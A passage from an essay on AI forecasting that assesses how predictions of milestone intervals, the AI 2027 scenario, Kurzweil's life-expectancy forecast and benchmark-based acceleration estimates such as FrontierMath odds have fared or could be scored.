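| AI capabilities a year or two ahead | Many | Mixed before 2024, mostly too slow since |
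| Arrival of human-level AI | 15 by 2012, and some since | All too early, as any lapsed date must be |
| Interval from human-level AI to later milestones | None | – |

A forecast of the interval between two milestones can be scored only after the first milestone has arrived and the predicted time has passed. Even if AGI arrived in 2026, as the leaders of Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed, the shortest interval Müller and Bostrom asked about, two years from AGI to superintelligence, would not end until 2028. Testing whether intervals shrink would take longer.

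In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, genius-level intelligence a few months later, and "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Minsky denied having said it, and other people at the laboratories thought the article was full of fabrications. The first milestone had not arrived by 1978, so the two shorter intervals never began.

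The next forecast to score is the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, taking about a year and a half instead of one year. By the same calculation, at 70% to 90% of the pace it would start between March and October 2027 and end between April 2028 and March 2029. But the pace comes from measurements made before the interval begins. If AI speeds up research less than the scenario assumes, the end date could be wrong by years even if the start date is right.

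Forecasts of acceleration outside AI have done poorly when their dates arrived. The doomsday equation for population failed, as did the dates Modis extrapolated exponentially from his milestones. Luu discusses another forecast, from Kurzweil's 2001 essay. Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy had risen by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth and almost half a year every year by 2001. He expected the gain to exceed a year every year within ten years, so that life expectancy would rise faster than people aged.

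Around 2001, life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the gains were, if anything, slowing. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date when he expected it to rise by at least a year per year from 2011 to 2029.

Luu thinks Kurzweil's predictions failed mainly because he expected exponential and accelerating growth in almost every field. In his life expectancy forecast, Kurzweil also rounded the yearly gain up to nearly half a year. That forecast's failure has much less bearing on AI, because better AI might make AI researchers several times faster, while longer lives don't do that for medical researchers.

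### A faster pace or a rising one

The recent underestimates of AI progress count against predictions that it would slow down after 2024. People who expect accelerating milestones often cite them as support, but whether they favor continuing acceleration depends on what the forecasters had assumed.

Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. Many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, those trends were 8 and 15 points a year, so a forecast halfway between them would have been 11.5. If progress continued at 15 points a year, that forecast would be 3.5 points too low after one year and 7 after two. If the pace rose again to 22 points in the second year, the forecast would still be 3.5 points too low after one year, but 14 after two.

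He also misread the early part of the curve. If a score's doubling time is constant, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects another two points in each period will underestimate the growth.

The surprising FrontierMath score in 2026 does not settle how much progress sped up that year, because the answer depends on the starting point used for 2025. A fair way to compare progress at different levels is to use the odds of solving a problem, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, which raised the odds about 23-fold in nine months, a rate of 67-fold a year. Epoch AI gives the best score around the start of 2025 as 2%, or 24% once OpenAI had announced its o3 model. Starting from 2%, the odds rose 33-fold in 2025, so progress in 2026 was only modestly faster on a logarithmic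 scale. Starting from 24%, the odds only doubled in 2025, so progress in 2026 looks much faster.

Forecasts by people who had already accepted the faster trend are more telling. If these people keep underestimating progress, the pace is probably still rising. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, which fits a faster but steady pace. But the AI Futures Project had built acceleration into its model and was still surprised by METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. That surprise is the best forecasting evidence that the pace is still rising, though it depends on one assessment of one company.
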